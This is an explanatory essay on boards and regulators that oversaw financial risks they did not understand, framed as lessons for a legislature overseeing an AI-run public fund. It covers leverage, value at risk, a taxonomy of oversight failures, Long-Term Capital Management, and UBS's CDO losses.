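# Boards that oversaw financial risks they did not understand, and the lessons for a public fund run by AI

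## Boards, delegated money and what it means not to understand a risk

A board of directors supervises the managers of a company, bank or fund and answers for the results. Directors seldom trade, lend or invest themselves. They hire people who do, limit the risks those people may take, and read reports on how they are doing. Regulators do a similar job from outside, and legislatures do it for public money. All of these bodies are overseers, meaning that they answer for money that others manage.

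Between 1994 and 2021, several overseers learned too late that their portfolios carried risks they had not grasped. Afterwards, the usual verdict was that the board "did not understand". That phrase covers different situations, and a remedy that works for one can be useless for another. The differences would also matter to a legislature overseeing an AI-run fund, meaning a public investment fund where an AI system makes portfolio decisions that human staff cannot check one by one.

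### Who decides what

*Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, is a standard description of the job of a bank's board. The board is ultimately responsible for strategy, financial soundness and key appointments, including the chief executive. It also approves the risk appetite, which sets in advance how much risk the bank will accept and of what kinds. Staff then turn the appetite into risk limits, numerical ceilings for each business. A board may delegate some of its functions to committees, but it remains responsible for them.

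The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) leaves most of a bank's daily and operational decisions to senior executives, but separating their tasks from the directors' can be difficult. *SR 21-4 / CA 21-2* (2021) reports that when the Federal Reserve reviewed its own letters to banks, it found that some of its demands had not clearly separated the two roles, and it listed 27 letters for possible revision or elimination.

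A board relies on other people to check the trading desk. The Basel Committee describes three lines of defence: the business units that take and manage the risks, risk and compliance staff independent of those units, and internal auditors who review both. The chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and be able to meet them without executives present, so that directors don't hear about the desk only from the people who run it.

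A bank regulator examines a bank and can impose penalties or compel changes in its practices or its board, but it does not pick the bank's strategy or staff. Regulators have an advantage over any single board because they see many firms and can compare them. But the Group of Thirty's *Toward Effective Governance of Financial Institutions* (2012), a report by a private body of senior financiers, officials and academics, cautions that supervisors will at best have an incomplete picture.

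Legislatures are even further removed from investment decisions. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil wealth abroad, is a clear example of this chain of delegation. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework*, the Storting (the parliament) gave the ministry formal responsibility for the fund by law, and the ministry wrote a mandate under which Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. The bank's executive board consists of the governor, two deputies and six outside members. It has delegated the daily work to a separate arm, Norges Bank Investment Management, according to that arm's *Governance structure*.

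Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model*, any decision of material importance to the fund's level of risk must go to the Storting, Norway's parliament, before it takes effect. Specialists rather than politicians choose individual investments because, according to the ministry's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), these decisions require in-depth knowledge of the markets. The members of the executive board, which sits between parliament and these specialists, face no formal statutory test of expertise, but the ministry reviews the board's expertise every year and counts challenging the bank's executives among the board's important functions.

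### Reliance on people who know more

A director who gives the job thirty days a year cannot retrace the work of several hundred traders, and a member of parliament has even less time. The Group of Thirty accept that the board therefore depends on management for information and for translating technical material into choices that call for business judgment. As a result, management writes most of what the board reads in order to supervise it. Directors have some sense of the problem. Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis*, cites a 2008 survey by the accounting firm KPMG of more than 1,000 audit committee members worldwide, in which only 38 percent were very satisfied with the risk reports they got from management.

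Overseers therefore rely on proxies, which are signs they use in place of their own understanding, such as a credit rating, a model's output or a run of good profits. They could not do the job without them. The Basel Committee accepts ratings and purchased models as inputs, on condition that the bank remains responsible for its own assessment and that risk staff tell the board what the models assume and where they may fall short. The Federal Reserve says boards should tell management what information they want and hire outside advisers when their own knowledge is not enough, which helps but gives the board another specialist it has to trust.

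The Group of Thirty proposes a stricter rule, that a risk "too complicated for a well-composed board to understand" is too complicated to accept. This is a good rule for risks that look complicated, but a board can apply it only if it notices that it does not understand the risk. It may not notice with a top-rated bond or a steady fee, because these look simple. The Group concedes in the same report that most boards would probably have given themselves passing grades in 2007.

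### Leverage, derivatives, counterparties and margin

Leverage is the ratio of assets to the owner's own money. A fund that has $1 billion of its own, borrows $24 billion and invests all of it has leverage of 25 to 1. If the assets rise 4 percent, the fund gains $1 billion before interest, doubling its original stake. If they fall 4 percent, it loses the entire stake. If they fall 2 percent, the fund has $500 million of its own money left and $24.5 billion of assets, so its leverage has risen to 49 to 1 without anybody deciding to take more risk.

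A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else; the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) lists a physical commodity, a stock index and an interest rate among the possibilities. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel and a fund signs a three-month contract with a bank. The bank will pay the fund $1 million for every dollar the price rises, and the fund will pay the bank $1 million for every dollar it falls. The fund now gains and loses as if it held a million barrels, worth $70 million, but it has bought no oil. As the Congressional Research Service notes, neither side of a derivative needs to own the underlying asset. A board that looks only at a list of purchases will miss the position.

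The bank is the fund's counterparty, the other side of the trade. If oil ends at $62, the fund owes $8 million, and if it cannot pay, the bank takes the loss. To protect itself, the bank asks the fund to post margin, which is collateral to cover possible losses. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, everyone with an open position on an exchange must post margin. If the fund posts $5 million in cash, its $70 million of exposure is leveraged 14 to 1, and a $5 drop in the oil price uses up the margin.

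At that point the bank asks for more money. A fund with spare cash pays and keeps the contract. A fund without it must sell something quickly or let the bank close the contract at a loss to the fund, even if oil would have recovered a month later. If the price is $62 and the fund has paid nothing more, the bank keeps the $5 million and is still $3 million short.

### Value at risk, and what it leaves out

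Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that, according to a model, a portfolio will not exceed on a stated share of days, such as 99 percent. Take a portfolio of $10 billion with a daily volatility of 1 percent, meaning that the standard deviation of its daily return is 1 percent, or $100 million. Suppose also that returns average about zero and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On such a curve 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so

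99% one-day VaR = 2.33 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $233 million.

With about 250 trading days in a year, the portfolio should lose at least $233 million on two or three of them. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* therefore recommends calling this figure "the minimum twice-a-year loss", though directors have often heard it described as the worst case. VaR does not measure how much more than $233 million the portfolio loses on those days.

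Because of this gap, VaR can miss a bad trade. A trader could sell a contract that earns a small fee on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $3 billion on the remaining one. On its own, this contract has a 99 percent VaR of zero, because the loss happens less often than one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall, which eCampusOntario's *Value-at-Risk* defines as the average of the worst cases, does capture the loss. Over the worst 1 percent of days, it is about $300 million. For the ordinary $10 billion portfolio above, expected shortfall is about $267 million, not far from its VaR.

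The VaR calculation assumes that returns follow a bell curve. A critical book chapter, also titled *Value-at-Risk*, compares that assumption with the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1896 to 2011. Normally distributed returns would have produced about 574 daily moves, up or down, of more than 2.33 standard deviations, but the index had 918. The volatility figure is an estimate too, usually based on recent history. If true volatility is 2 percent but the last few calm years made it look like 1 percent, the VaR for the same holdings should have been $466 million instead of $233 million.

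A one-day measure also assumes that the owner could sell the whole holding in a day. If selling takes ten days, and each day's return is independent of the last, the loss threshold is multiplied by the square root of ten, to about $737 million. In a panic, daily returns are not independent, and a large holder's own sales push the price down. Each bank modelled itself as a small player in its market, which Kirkpatrick names among the technical assumptions that arguably made the banks' models fail.

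With leverage, these omissions can threaten the portfolio's survival. At 25 to 1, only $400 million of the $10 billion portfolio is the owner's money, and a 4 percent fall would wipe it out. Under the normal curve, a one-day fall of that size, four standard deviations, should happen about once in 125 years of trading, but the Dow fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987.

### Four ways of not understanding, and unwillingness

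After 2008, commentators blamed boards but disagreed about what they had done wrong. *Directors' Duty to Monitor* (Lee, 2016) collects their verdicts. One writer held that boards had not understood the risks, another that directors lacked information that members of management had, and a third that boards had sat by in silence. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge suggested that the fault perhaps lay less with negligent directors than with risk management itself, which was still an uncertain and underdeveloped practice. Lee also quotes an international group of supervisors to whom several senior managers had admitted a disparity between the risks their firms took and the risks their boards perceived. That disparity is equally consistent with boards that were not told about the risks and boards that misread the papers they had.

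Three questions help separate the possibilities. Who knew about the risk? When did they learn of it, relative to the decision? Would a clear explanation have changed the decision if the overseer had received it in time?

An overseer is uninformed if nobody gave it the facts. The sign is a dated document from lower in the organisation, such as an e-mail, a limit report or a risk officer's memo, that shows somebody knew before the loss, together with board papers that omit the matter. In such a case, telling the board would have changed its decision. Kirkpatrick reports that in a number of banks information about exposures did not reach the board, or even senior management.

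An unskilled overseer had the facts but could not follow how the loss would arise. The crucial page is in the board's own file, and the person who wrote it understood it, but the directors could not have explained in their own words what would have to happen for the money to be lost. Again, giving them a clear explanation, rather than more documents, would have changed the outcome.

In a case of model error, the overseer or its staff followed a model that was wrong or that they misused. Nobody in the chain of command knew the true risk, because everyone was looking at the same number, and nobody in the institution had yet worked out the explanation that would have changed the decision. A competent outsider with the same data would have found the fault in a few weeks.

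A risk is uncheckable if nobody could have verified it with the time, data or computation available before the decision. The only honest report to the board would have been that the size of the risk was unknown, so the third question becomes whether the board would have gone ahead after hearing that.

An unwilling overseer received an explanation of the risk in time and understood it well enough to act, but did not. This failure of will is easy to mistake for a failure of understanding, because directors facing a lawsuit or an inquiry have a strong reason to say they never knew. Dated records are therefore better evidence than recollections, and the Basel Committee wants boards to keep minutes that show dissenting opinions as well as decisions.

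The headings apply to particular people at particular times, so one loss can fall under several. For example, traders may follow a bad model while their board hears nothing about the trade. The line between uninformed and unwilling is not always clear. Directors who never thought to ask were uninformed, perhaps culpably, while those who suspected the answer and avoided asking count as unwilling. The third question is the weakest because it concerns a decision that nobody took, and hindsight makes every explanation look clearer than it would have been at the time.

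### The same loss five times

Suppose a state education fund has $2 billion and a board of trustees. Its managers sign a five-year contract with a bank. The bank pays the fund $20 million a year, and in return the fund must pay the bank $40 million for each percentage point by which office prices fall beyond the first ten. For two years the trustees see a small, reliable profit. In the third year, office prices are 20 percent below their starting level, and the fund owes $400 million, a fifth of its assets.

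Perhaps the managers' reports showed the $20 million as "fee income" and left out the rest. The fund's risk officer had calculated the $400 million and sent the figure to her superior, who filed it without telling the board. In that case the trustees were uninformed, and they needed a risk officer who could report directly to them and a rule that every report include how much a contract could cost the fund.

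Alternatively, the payment formula may have been in the papers, on page 60, but the trustees took "beyond the first ten" to mean that the fund could lose at most ten percent of the contract's value, and voted yes. Direct access to the risk officer does little for a board that is unskilled in this way. It needs members or advisers who can work through the formula, or a one-line table showing that if prices fall 20 percent, the fund pays $400 million.

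Suppose the trustees understood the formula perfectly. Staff showed them a model which estimated that a 20 percent fall in prices would happen once in a thousand years. The model drew on eleven years of rising prices, while public records going back fifty years contained two such falls. The error was in the model, so better-educated trustees given the same estimate would have voted the same way. An independent reviewer helps by testing the model, comparing its past forecasts with results, and asking what happens if it is wrong.

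Suppose instead that the payment depends on how many of 60 private property companies fail together. The companies guarantee one another's debts and keep the guarantees secret, so the trustees lack the data to assess the risk. Even with the data, the calculation could be impractical. Sixty companies can fail or survive in 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, over a billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 36 years. Testing a random sample is much faster and often good enough, but it can miss a few ruinous combinations, especially if whoever picked the companies knew which ones were ruinous. Training and reporting lines don't help with a risk that can't be checked, but the trustees can refuse the contract, cap the payment, or keep enough cash to survive the largest possible payment. The Basel Committee takes the same view of complicated corporate structures, which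 it says a bank should approve only if it can properly identify, assess and manage their material risks.

Finally, the trustees may have had the one-line table on the day of the vote, understood it, and signed anyway because the fees covered a shortfall in the school budget before an election. In that case, they were unwilling to act on what they knew, and every remedy above would have given them something they already had. Only a change in their incentives, a legal penalty, or another body with the power to stop them would have saved the $400 million.

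Reformers who mistake a board's lack of skill for a lack of information will send it longer reports, which can make the problem worse by burying the important facts. The Basel Committee asks for risk information that is concise and in order of priority, so that detail does not overwhelm directors.

### The main cases

The table lists the main cases by date. Two of them involve pooled debt. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pools debts and is sold in slices, or tranches, that take losses in order, with "super-senior" tranches last. The figures for UBS and the German banks come from Kirkpatrick, and the others are commonly reported totals, rounded.

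| Year | Case | Overseer | Instrument | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Orange County, California | Elected board of supervisors | Leveraged fund of interest-rate securities | About $1.6–1.7 billion |
| 1998 | Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund | Lending banks' boards and their regulators | Leveraged bond trades and derivatives | About $4.6 billion |
| 2007 | UBS | Board of directors | Super-senior CDO tranches tied to US subprime mortgages | $18.7 billion |
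| 2007–08 | German Landesbanken (state-owned regional banks) and IKB | Supervisory boards, with local politicians among the members | Higher-yielding foreign assets, some in off-balance-sheet vehicles | $21 billion |
| 2012 | JPMorgan Chase, the "London Whale" | Board of directors and bank regulators | Credit derivatives | About $6.2 billion |
| 2021 | Credit Suisse, after the default of the investment firm Archegos | Board of directors | A client's leveraged share derivatives | About $5.5 billion |

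The sums are not strictly comparable. The UBS figure is what the bank had to recognise by the end of 2007, while the German figure is the total of write-offs at several banks up to May 2008. Credit Suisse lost its money as the counterparty to a client's bets. The money lost in Orange County belonged to the county and to the schools, cities and other local bodies that had invested in its fund.

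## Trust in specialists at Long-Term Capital Management

A board that delegates hands over decisions but keeps some way of checking them, such as position reports, limits, or a risk officer who does not work for the traders. An overseer that defers to specialists also gives up the means of checking, because it believes they are so able that a check would add nothing.

Some of the world's largest banks trusted Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in this way. LTCM ran a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and the wealthy. John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader from the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994. His partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board and the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in 1997. LTCM was a partnership with no outside board. William McDonough, president of the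 New York Fed, reminded Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998) that the Federal Reserve had no authority over it. Oversight therefore fell to the boards of LTCM's lenders and investors, and to the regulators of those firms.

### A convergence trade

LTCM's basic trade was a bet that two prices would return to their usual relationship. McDonough's example is corporate bonds and US Treasury bonds. Corporate bonds yield more because companies can default, and the difference in yields is called the spread. Suppose the spread has stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points for years and is now 1.0. The fund buys $1 billion of corporate bonds. It also borrows $1 billion of Treasuries and sells them, planning to buy them back later. If all interest rates rise together, the fund loses on the corporate bonds and gains about as much on the Treasuries it sold, so only the spread matters.

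If each point of yield moves the bonds' price by about 8 percent, the fund makes $16 million when the spread returns to 0.8 and loses $40 million when it widens to 1.5. A gain of $16 million on $1 billion is small, so the fund borrows nearly all the money and pledges the bonds as collateral. With $40 million of its own in the trade, it earns 40 percent in the good case and loses everything in the bad one.

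### From $4.8 billion to a rescue

LTCM ran many variations of this trade in many countries. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators), puts the fund's returns after fees at about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly under 20 percent in 1997. At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors. This cut the fund's capital to $4.8 billion, but they apparently kept its positions as large as before.

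The fund's accounts for that date showed leverage of about 28 to 1, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. With the earlier capital of $7.5 billion, the same assets would have meant leverage of about 18 to 1. The fund also held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion, which grew to about $1.4 trillion by August 1998. Notional value is the face amount used to calculate payments, and the sum at risk is usually much smaller.

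By the end of July 1998 the fund's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion. On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought safe ones, and spreads widened almost everywhere. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, leaving it with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, a ratio of assets to capital of about 54 to 1.

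On 2 September the partners wrote to their investors that the fund had lost 52 percent that year and needed new capital. The news got out within days. Counterparties then demanded as much collateral as they could, often by valuing the fund's positions at what a forced sale would bring. The fund struggled to raise cash because its positions were too large to sell quickly. By 21 September it was at risk of defaulting within two days.

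LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion if it failed. Regulators told the GAO that the fund's major creditors could survive these losses. McDonough was more worried that dozens of firms would close out hundreds of billions of dollars of trades at once and that some credit markets would stop working for days. The New York Fed brought the main creditors together in its offices. On 23 September, after a rival offer for the portfolio had lapsed, fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund. The Fed contributed no money, though the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) notes that many people criticised its involvement.

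### Why no lender saw the whole position

LTCM dealt with more than 75 counterparties. Each bank knew its own trades with the fund and usually held collateral for whatever the fund owed it that day, but could not tell how many similar bets the fund had placed elsewhere. The balance sheets and income statements LTCM sent out revealed little about where its risks were concentrated. The President's Working Group concluded that investors and counterparties had, by most accounts, made minimal efforts to scrutinise the fund. They tolerated the secrecy because of the partners' stature, their record and the profits from doing business with them.

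Collateral made it easier for banks to accept LTCM's secrecy. But it covered what the fund owed at current prices, and many banks did not ask for more to cover what the fund might owe if prices moved sharply. Some had let LTCM open trades without posting any margin.

The missing information was fairly easy to gather. Officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury learned the broad outlines of LTCM's major positions in a single meeting at the fund on Sunday 20 September. A desperate fund opens its books more readily than a successful one, and a bank that had insisted on seeing them in 1997 might have lost the business to a rival. Still, LTCM's lenders were uninformed partly by choice. The fund's officials told the GAO that some other firms had refused to deal with it because they thought it would not tell them enough about its strategies.

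### Why the models understated joint losses

LTCM maintained that its fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500 share index. That claim depended on its many trades not losing money together. If each of n trades has a daily volatility of s, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then

volatility of the whole = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

A portfolio of 25 trades, each with a volatility of $10 million, has a total volatility of $50 million if the trades are independent (ρ = 0). If the correlation between each pair of trades rises to 0.5, the same portfolio has a volatility of about $180 million.

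This is roughly what happened in August 1998. LTCM had spread its money over many countries and markets, but the President's Working Group found that the fund was making much the same bet in all of them, that spreads would narrow. Its models, and those of some lenders, relied too heavily on recent price data from a calmer period, as value-at-risk models often do. They also underestimated how much the fund's own trading moved prices, even though LTCM held well over 10 percent of all open contracts in a few futures markets.

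The lenders lacked information, and this was also an error in their models. A stress test that assumed all the spreads would widen at once would have shown the danger without a better forecast, but McDonough told Congress that nobody had done adequate testing of that kind.

### Regulators who relied on the lenders

The GAO's main finding was that banks and securities firms had failed to enforce their own credit standards. Regulators blamed competition for hedge fund business, several years of prosperity and a "halo" effect, in which lenders looked at the partners' credentials instead of doing the usual credit analysis. After the crisis, examiners found that banks had relied mainly on collateral and that brokers had often departed from their own written policies when making credit decisions.

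Before the crisis, regulators had trusted lenders to oversee hedge funds. Days before his officials visited LTCM, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told a House committee that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money". The previous winter, the Fed had surveyed several large banks about hedge funds, and LTCM's name came up. The banks described adequate procedures, but the examiners did not independently verify them. Many of the banks were relying on the reputations of LTCM's partners.

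In March 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, received accounts showing that Long-Term Capital Management had 28-to-1 leverage and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. Its staff, who received over 1,000 such statements a year, found no compliance problem. Their job was to look for fraud and market manipulation, and they had no authority to judge whether a fund's investments were prudent. The leverage did not look unusual either, since Goldman Sachs had leverage of 34 to 1 and Merrill Lynch 30 to 1 in 1998, though securities firms generally held less volatile assets and had other sources of income.

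The CFTC did not pass LTCM's accounts to other regulators. The GAO doubts that sharing them would have been enough, because bank examiners looked at each bank's exposure after subtracting collateral, and on that measure LTCM seemed minor. To see the risk, examiners would have had to add up the gross exposures across the whole industry.

### UBS and the Italian foreign exchange office

Union Bank of Switzerland, which merged with a rival in 1998 to form today's UBS, trusted LTCM less blindly than its huge loss suggests. The Independent's *UBS knew of LTCM lending breach in 1996* describes a leaked internal paper written in December 1996 by the bank's credit officers in New York. They had recommended refusing credit to LTCM in 1994, but the bank approved it anyway "for business reasons". The paper put LTCM's leverage at 27.2 to 1 on its balance sheet and assumed at least 250 to 1 in total.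 The larger figure was a guess, and it makes sense only if derivatives are counted at their full notional value. The newspaper applied the warning to the bank's whole $1 billion investment, but the bank made much of that investment after the paper was written.

In *Another fine mess at UBS*, Shirreff describes the 1997 deal. UBS sold LTCM, for $300 million, the right to buy shares in LTCM's own fund seven years later. UBS bought $800 million of the shares so that it could deliver them, and the deal also let it invest another $266 million directly. If the fund did well, LTCM would take the gains on the $800 million. UBS had priced the deal to resemble a loan, but it was exposed to a shareholder's losses. If the shares became worthless, it would lose the $800 million less the $300 million premium, plus its own $266 million, for a total of $766 million before funding costs.

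The bank wrote off 950 million Swiss francs (about $678 million, according to CBS News), close to that maximum. Vice-chairman Alex Krauer said the news had struck the board like lightning. But *Knives out in UBS boardroom shake-up*, in The Independent, cited sources close to the bank who said the chairman, Mathis Cabiallavetta, had approved the transaction himself. He resigned, and the bank's internal review found shortcomings in its risk management but no gross negligence. The leaked paper deserves more weight than the anonymous sources, and it suggests that whoever overruled the credit officers in 1994 was unwilling to act on a warning. The other directors may simply have been uninformed.

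Italy's foreign exchange office, an arm of the central bank, invested public reserves in LTCM. L'Unità (1998) reported that Antonio Fazio, governor of the Bank of Italy, said the office had put $100 million into the fund. The investment had so far produced $123 million in profits, he said, though much of the original capital was now at risk. He added that the office had later bought $150 million of LTCM bonds, which had caused no trouble so far. Fazio called the holdings "pilot portfolios" and said they made up 1 percent of Italy's reserves.

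If the office had received those profits in cash, it would have come out ahead even after losing the whole $100 million, but that does not show that its board understood the risk in 1994. The Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, recorded a question about why the board had approved the investment. According to the question, Fazio and two other leading figures in Italian finance, Lamberto Dini and Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, had sat on the board.

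### May a lender trust eminent people unseen?

A lender to LTCM could argue that it didn't need to see the fund's positions because the partners were exceptionally able, had an excellent record, and had their own money in the fund. Such people, the lender would reason, would not take a risk that could ruin them.

The partners were skilled at pricing securities, but a lender could not infer from that skill how much risk they had chosen to take with each dollar of capital. They had their own money in the fund, which gave them a reason to be careful but also a reason to increase leverage, because higher returns on a smaller capital base made them richer. Their stake did not protect against an honest mistake in the models.

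A fund's record, which is what persuades most people, proves much less than it seems to. A strategy that makes good money in most years but has a 5 percent chance of ruin in each has about an 81 percent chance (0.95<sup>4</sup>) of four clean years in a row. A safe strategy would always show the same record, so four good years do little to distinguish the two. A lender who at first thinks a fund is equally likely to be safe or dangerous should still put the chance of danger at 45 percent after four clean years (0.81 ÷ 1.81). A dangerous fund's chance of a clean record falls below 5 percent only after 59 years. Even a much longer run than LTCM's, such as that of Orange County's treasurer Robert Citron, is weak evidence against a rare disaster.

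Very high profits can be evidence of danger. If dangerous funds are three times as likely as safe ones to return 40 percent, the same lender should now put the chance that the fund is dangerous at about 71 percent. The 5 percent and the factor of three are only illustrations, since nobody knows LTCM's true odds. LTCM's early record was also flawed evidence. The partners earned it before they handed back $2.7 billion and raised the leverage, so it came from a safer fund than the one the banks were lending to in 1998.

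LTCM's defenders reply that the partners were right about prices. Many of the spreads later narrowed, and by most accounts the rescuers got their money back with a small profit. They argue that the fund failed because it ran out of funding at the worst moment, and that the specialists' judgment of value deserved the trust it got.

This is partly right, but the funding was part of the strategy. In the example above, suppose the spread widens from 1.0 to 1.5 and then falls to 0.7. An investor who used no borrowed money ends up $24 million ahead. The fund with $40 million of its own loses all of it when the spread reaches 1.5, and its lenders close the trade before the recovery. LTCM's rescuers could wait only because they had put in another $3.6 billion, and by preventing a forced sale they also helped bring about the prices they were waiting for.

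The reply also undermines the case for trusting the partners without scrutiny. The banks had credit departments to ask whether a borrower could find the cash if all its counterparties demanded collateral in the same week. That is an ordinary credit question, though a banker may well know less than a Nobel laureate about the proper spread between two bonds.

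## Structured credit and what bank boards knew before 2008

Unlike LTCM's lenders, who could not see the fund's positions, the banks that lost the most on mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008 owned the securities, and their own employees had designed many of them. Yet their directors and chief executives learned of the danger only as the losses began. One popular explanation is that nobody could have understood such complicated securities. Another is that the people making them fully understood them and sold them anyway.

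### Complexity and opacity

An instrument is complex if its payments depend on many separate things and take many steps to calculate. This complexity is a property of the contract, so it is the same for everyone who reads it. Opacity also depends on the observer, because an instrument is opaque to someone who lacks the data, training or computing time to work out how it could lose money.

Even a simple loan can be opaque to the lender if the borrower, say a shopkeeper, has secret debts. A pool of 5,000 mortgages is complex, but an analyst with the loan files and good software can understand it fairly well, while a director of the same bank may see only a name and a credit rating. A security's complexity therefore doesn't prove that nobody at the bank could have understood it.

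### A CDO made from two loans

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates a CDO with two loans. Each loan has a 10 percent chance of default and pays $1, or nothing if it defaults. A bank pools the loans and sells two tranches, each promising $1. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays nothing if either loan defaults, while the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default.

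If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior tranche 19 percent. If the loans always default together, each tranche fails 10 percent of the time. The average loss on the pair is 20 cents in both cases. Correlation changes only how the tranches share that loss, and the more the loans default together, the more of it falls on the senior investor, who paid for safety.

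A bank can repeat the process by pooling the junior tranche above with an identical one from another pair of loans and cutting the pool in two again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6 percent of the time (0.19 × 0.19) if all four loans are independent. The bank has used two tranches that were riskier than any of the loans to make one that looks almost three times as safe as a loan. But if the four loans always default together, the new senior tranche is exactly as risky as a loan.

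Banks repackaged mortgage debt on a huge scale. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* reports that few investors wanted the lower slices of mortgage securities, so bankers pooled those slices into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and obtained top ratings for most of the result. They argued that if one security went bad, another was unlikely to go bad at the same time. Coval and colleagues report that by 2006, 55 percent of CDOs by value were backed by other structured securities, up from 2.6 percent in 1998.

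### The Gaussian copula and its correlation input

Real loans lie somewhere between independence and perfect coincidence. The standard way to model this was the Gaussian copula. It gives every loan a random score X from a bell curve, and the loan defaults if its score is below a cut-off. For a 10 percent chance of default, the cut-off is −1.28. In the simplest version, a shared term links the scores:

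X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z.

M is a single draw that all the loans share and stands for something like the state of the economy, while Z is drawn separately for each loan. The correlation input ρ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the shared draw matters. In the two-loan CDO, the senior tranche fails 1 percent of the time if ρ is 0, about 1.7 percent if it is 0.2, about 3.2 percent if it is 0.5, and 10 percent if it is 1.

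Loan files don't show ρ, the correlation between defaults, so modellers have to infer it from how defaults clustered in the past. Subprime lending (mortgages to people with weak credit records) had almost no history to use. It grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Many pools also contained loans from the same regions and years, which was good reason to expect those loans to default together.

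Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how much a wrong input matters. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and repaid half its value if it defaulted. The correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The first 6 percent of a pool's losses fell on a junior tranche, the next 6 percent on a middle tranche, and the rest on a senior tranche. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool at the same points to make a CDO of CDOs. The table gives the letter grade each tranche would earn, without pluses and minuses. AAA is the highest grade, BBB is the lowest that counts as investment grade, and C is close to default.

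| Assumption changed | Senior tranche of a CDO | Middle tranche of the CDO of CDOs | Senior tranche of the CDO of CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.6 instead of 0.2 | BBB | C | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% instead of 5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |

The second round of slicing is fragile because it uses thin tranches, each covering a narrow range of losses. If half of each defaulted bond's value is recovered, a middle tranche loses nothing until 12 percent of the bonds in its pool default, and it is worthless once 24 percent have. In a bad year many such tranches lose all their value at about the same time. These numbers are meant to resemble the market broadly rather than to match any part of it. The assumption that different pools never fail together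 was generous, since a fall in house prices across the country hit all the mortgage pools at once. One index of 20 BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 to about 5 by August 2008.

### UBS: $50 billion that the risk reports left out

UBS made CDOs to sell. Few outside investors wanted the super-senior tranches, because they paid so little interest, so the CDO desk kept them. UBS lent to its own trading desks on cheap terms, so a large enough holding made money even at a tiny margin. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a public summary of the regulator's inquiry, the desk held $50 billion of these tranches by the eve of the crisis. UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on them, roughly half of its $42.8 billion of write-downs up to mid-2008. (The smaller figure in the table of cases above covers only 2007.)

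The regulator concluded that UBS did not know the extent or nature of its exposure until August 2007. The traders knew what they had bought, but senior management did not see the position because its reports left out anything that counted as hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. A $1 billion tranche with 4 percent protection could still lose $960 million, but the reports showed it as zero. Because the super-seniors were rated AAA, the risk staff also treated them as adding nothing to value at risk, and so left them out of key internal reports.

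Several people at UBS understood part of the risk. The bank's mortgage analysts published warnings about subprime loans and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses. The internal auditors came closer to recognizing the danger. They told a group risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO can be wiped out quickly, leaving the top one exposed. The committee was meeting about losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house fund that UBS closed in May 2007. It asked for a thorough review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

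UBS also passed up limits on size, a protection that did not depend on understanding correlation. Senior managers had discussed limits on balance sheet growth since 2005, but in March 2007 the same risk committee turned down a request for hard limits, which UBS did not introduce until the middle of that year. Most business lines also had no ceiling on the face value of their holdings. Such a ceiling would have stopped the desk well short of $50 billion even if everyone at the bank had still believed the tranches were safe.

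The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. The Commission was not entirely neutral, because it relied heavily on UBS's own inquiry and, as the bank's supervisor throughout, had its own reasons to find that the crisis was hard to foresee. But the desk's actions support the finding. It added super-seniors in the second quarter of 2007, and its managers considered asking for higher limits to hold more. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the bank's account to its shareholders, adds that the stress tests and value-at-risk figures were based on five years of relatively good markets.

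The UBS board did not know the size of the holding, and the staff who measured its risk made a model error. Telling the directors about the $50 billion would have done limited good unless the error was also corrected, because whoever told them would have added that the holding was safe.

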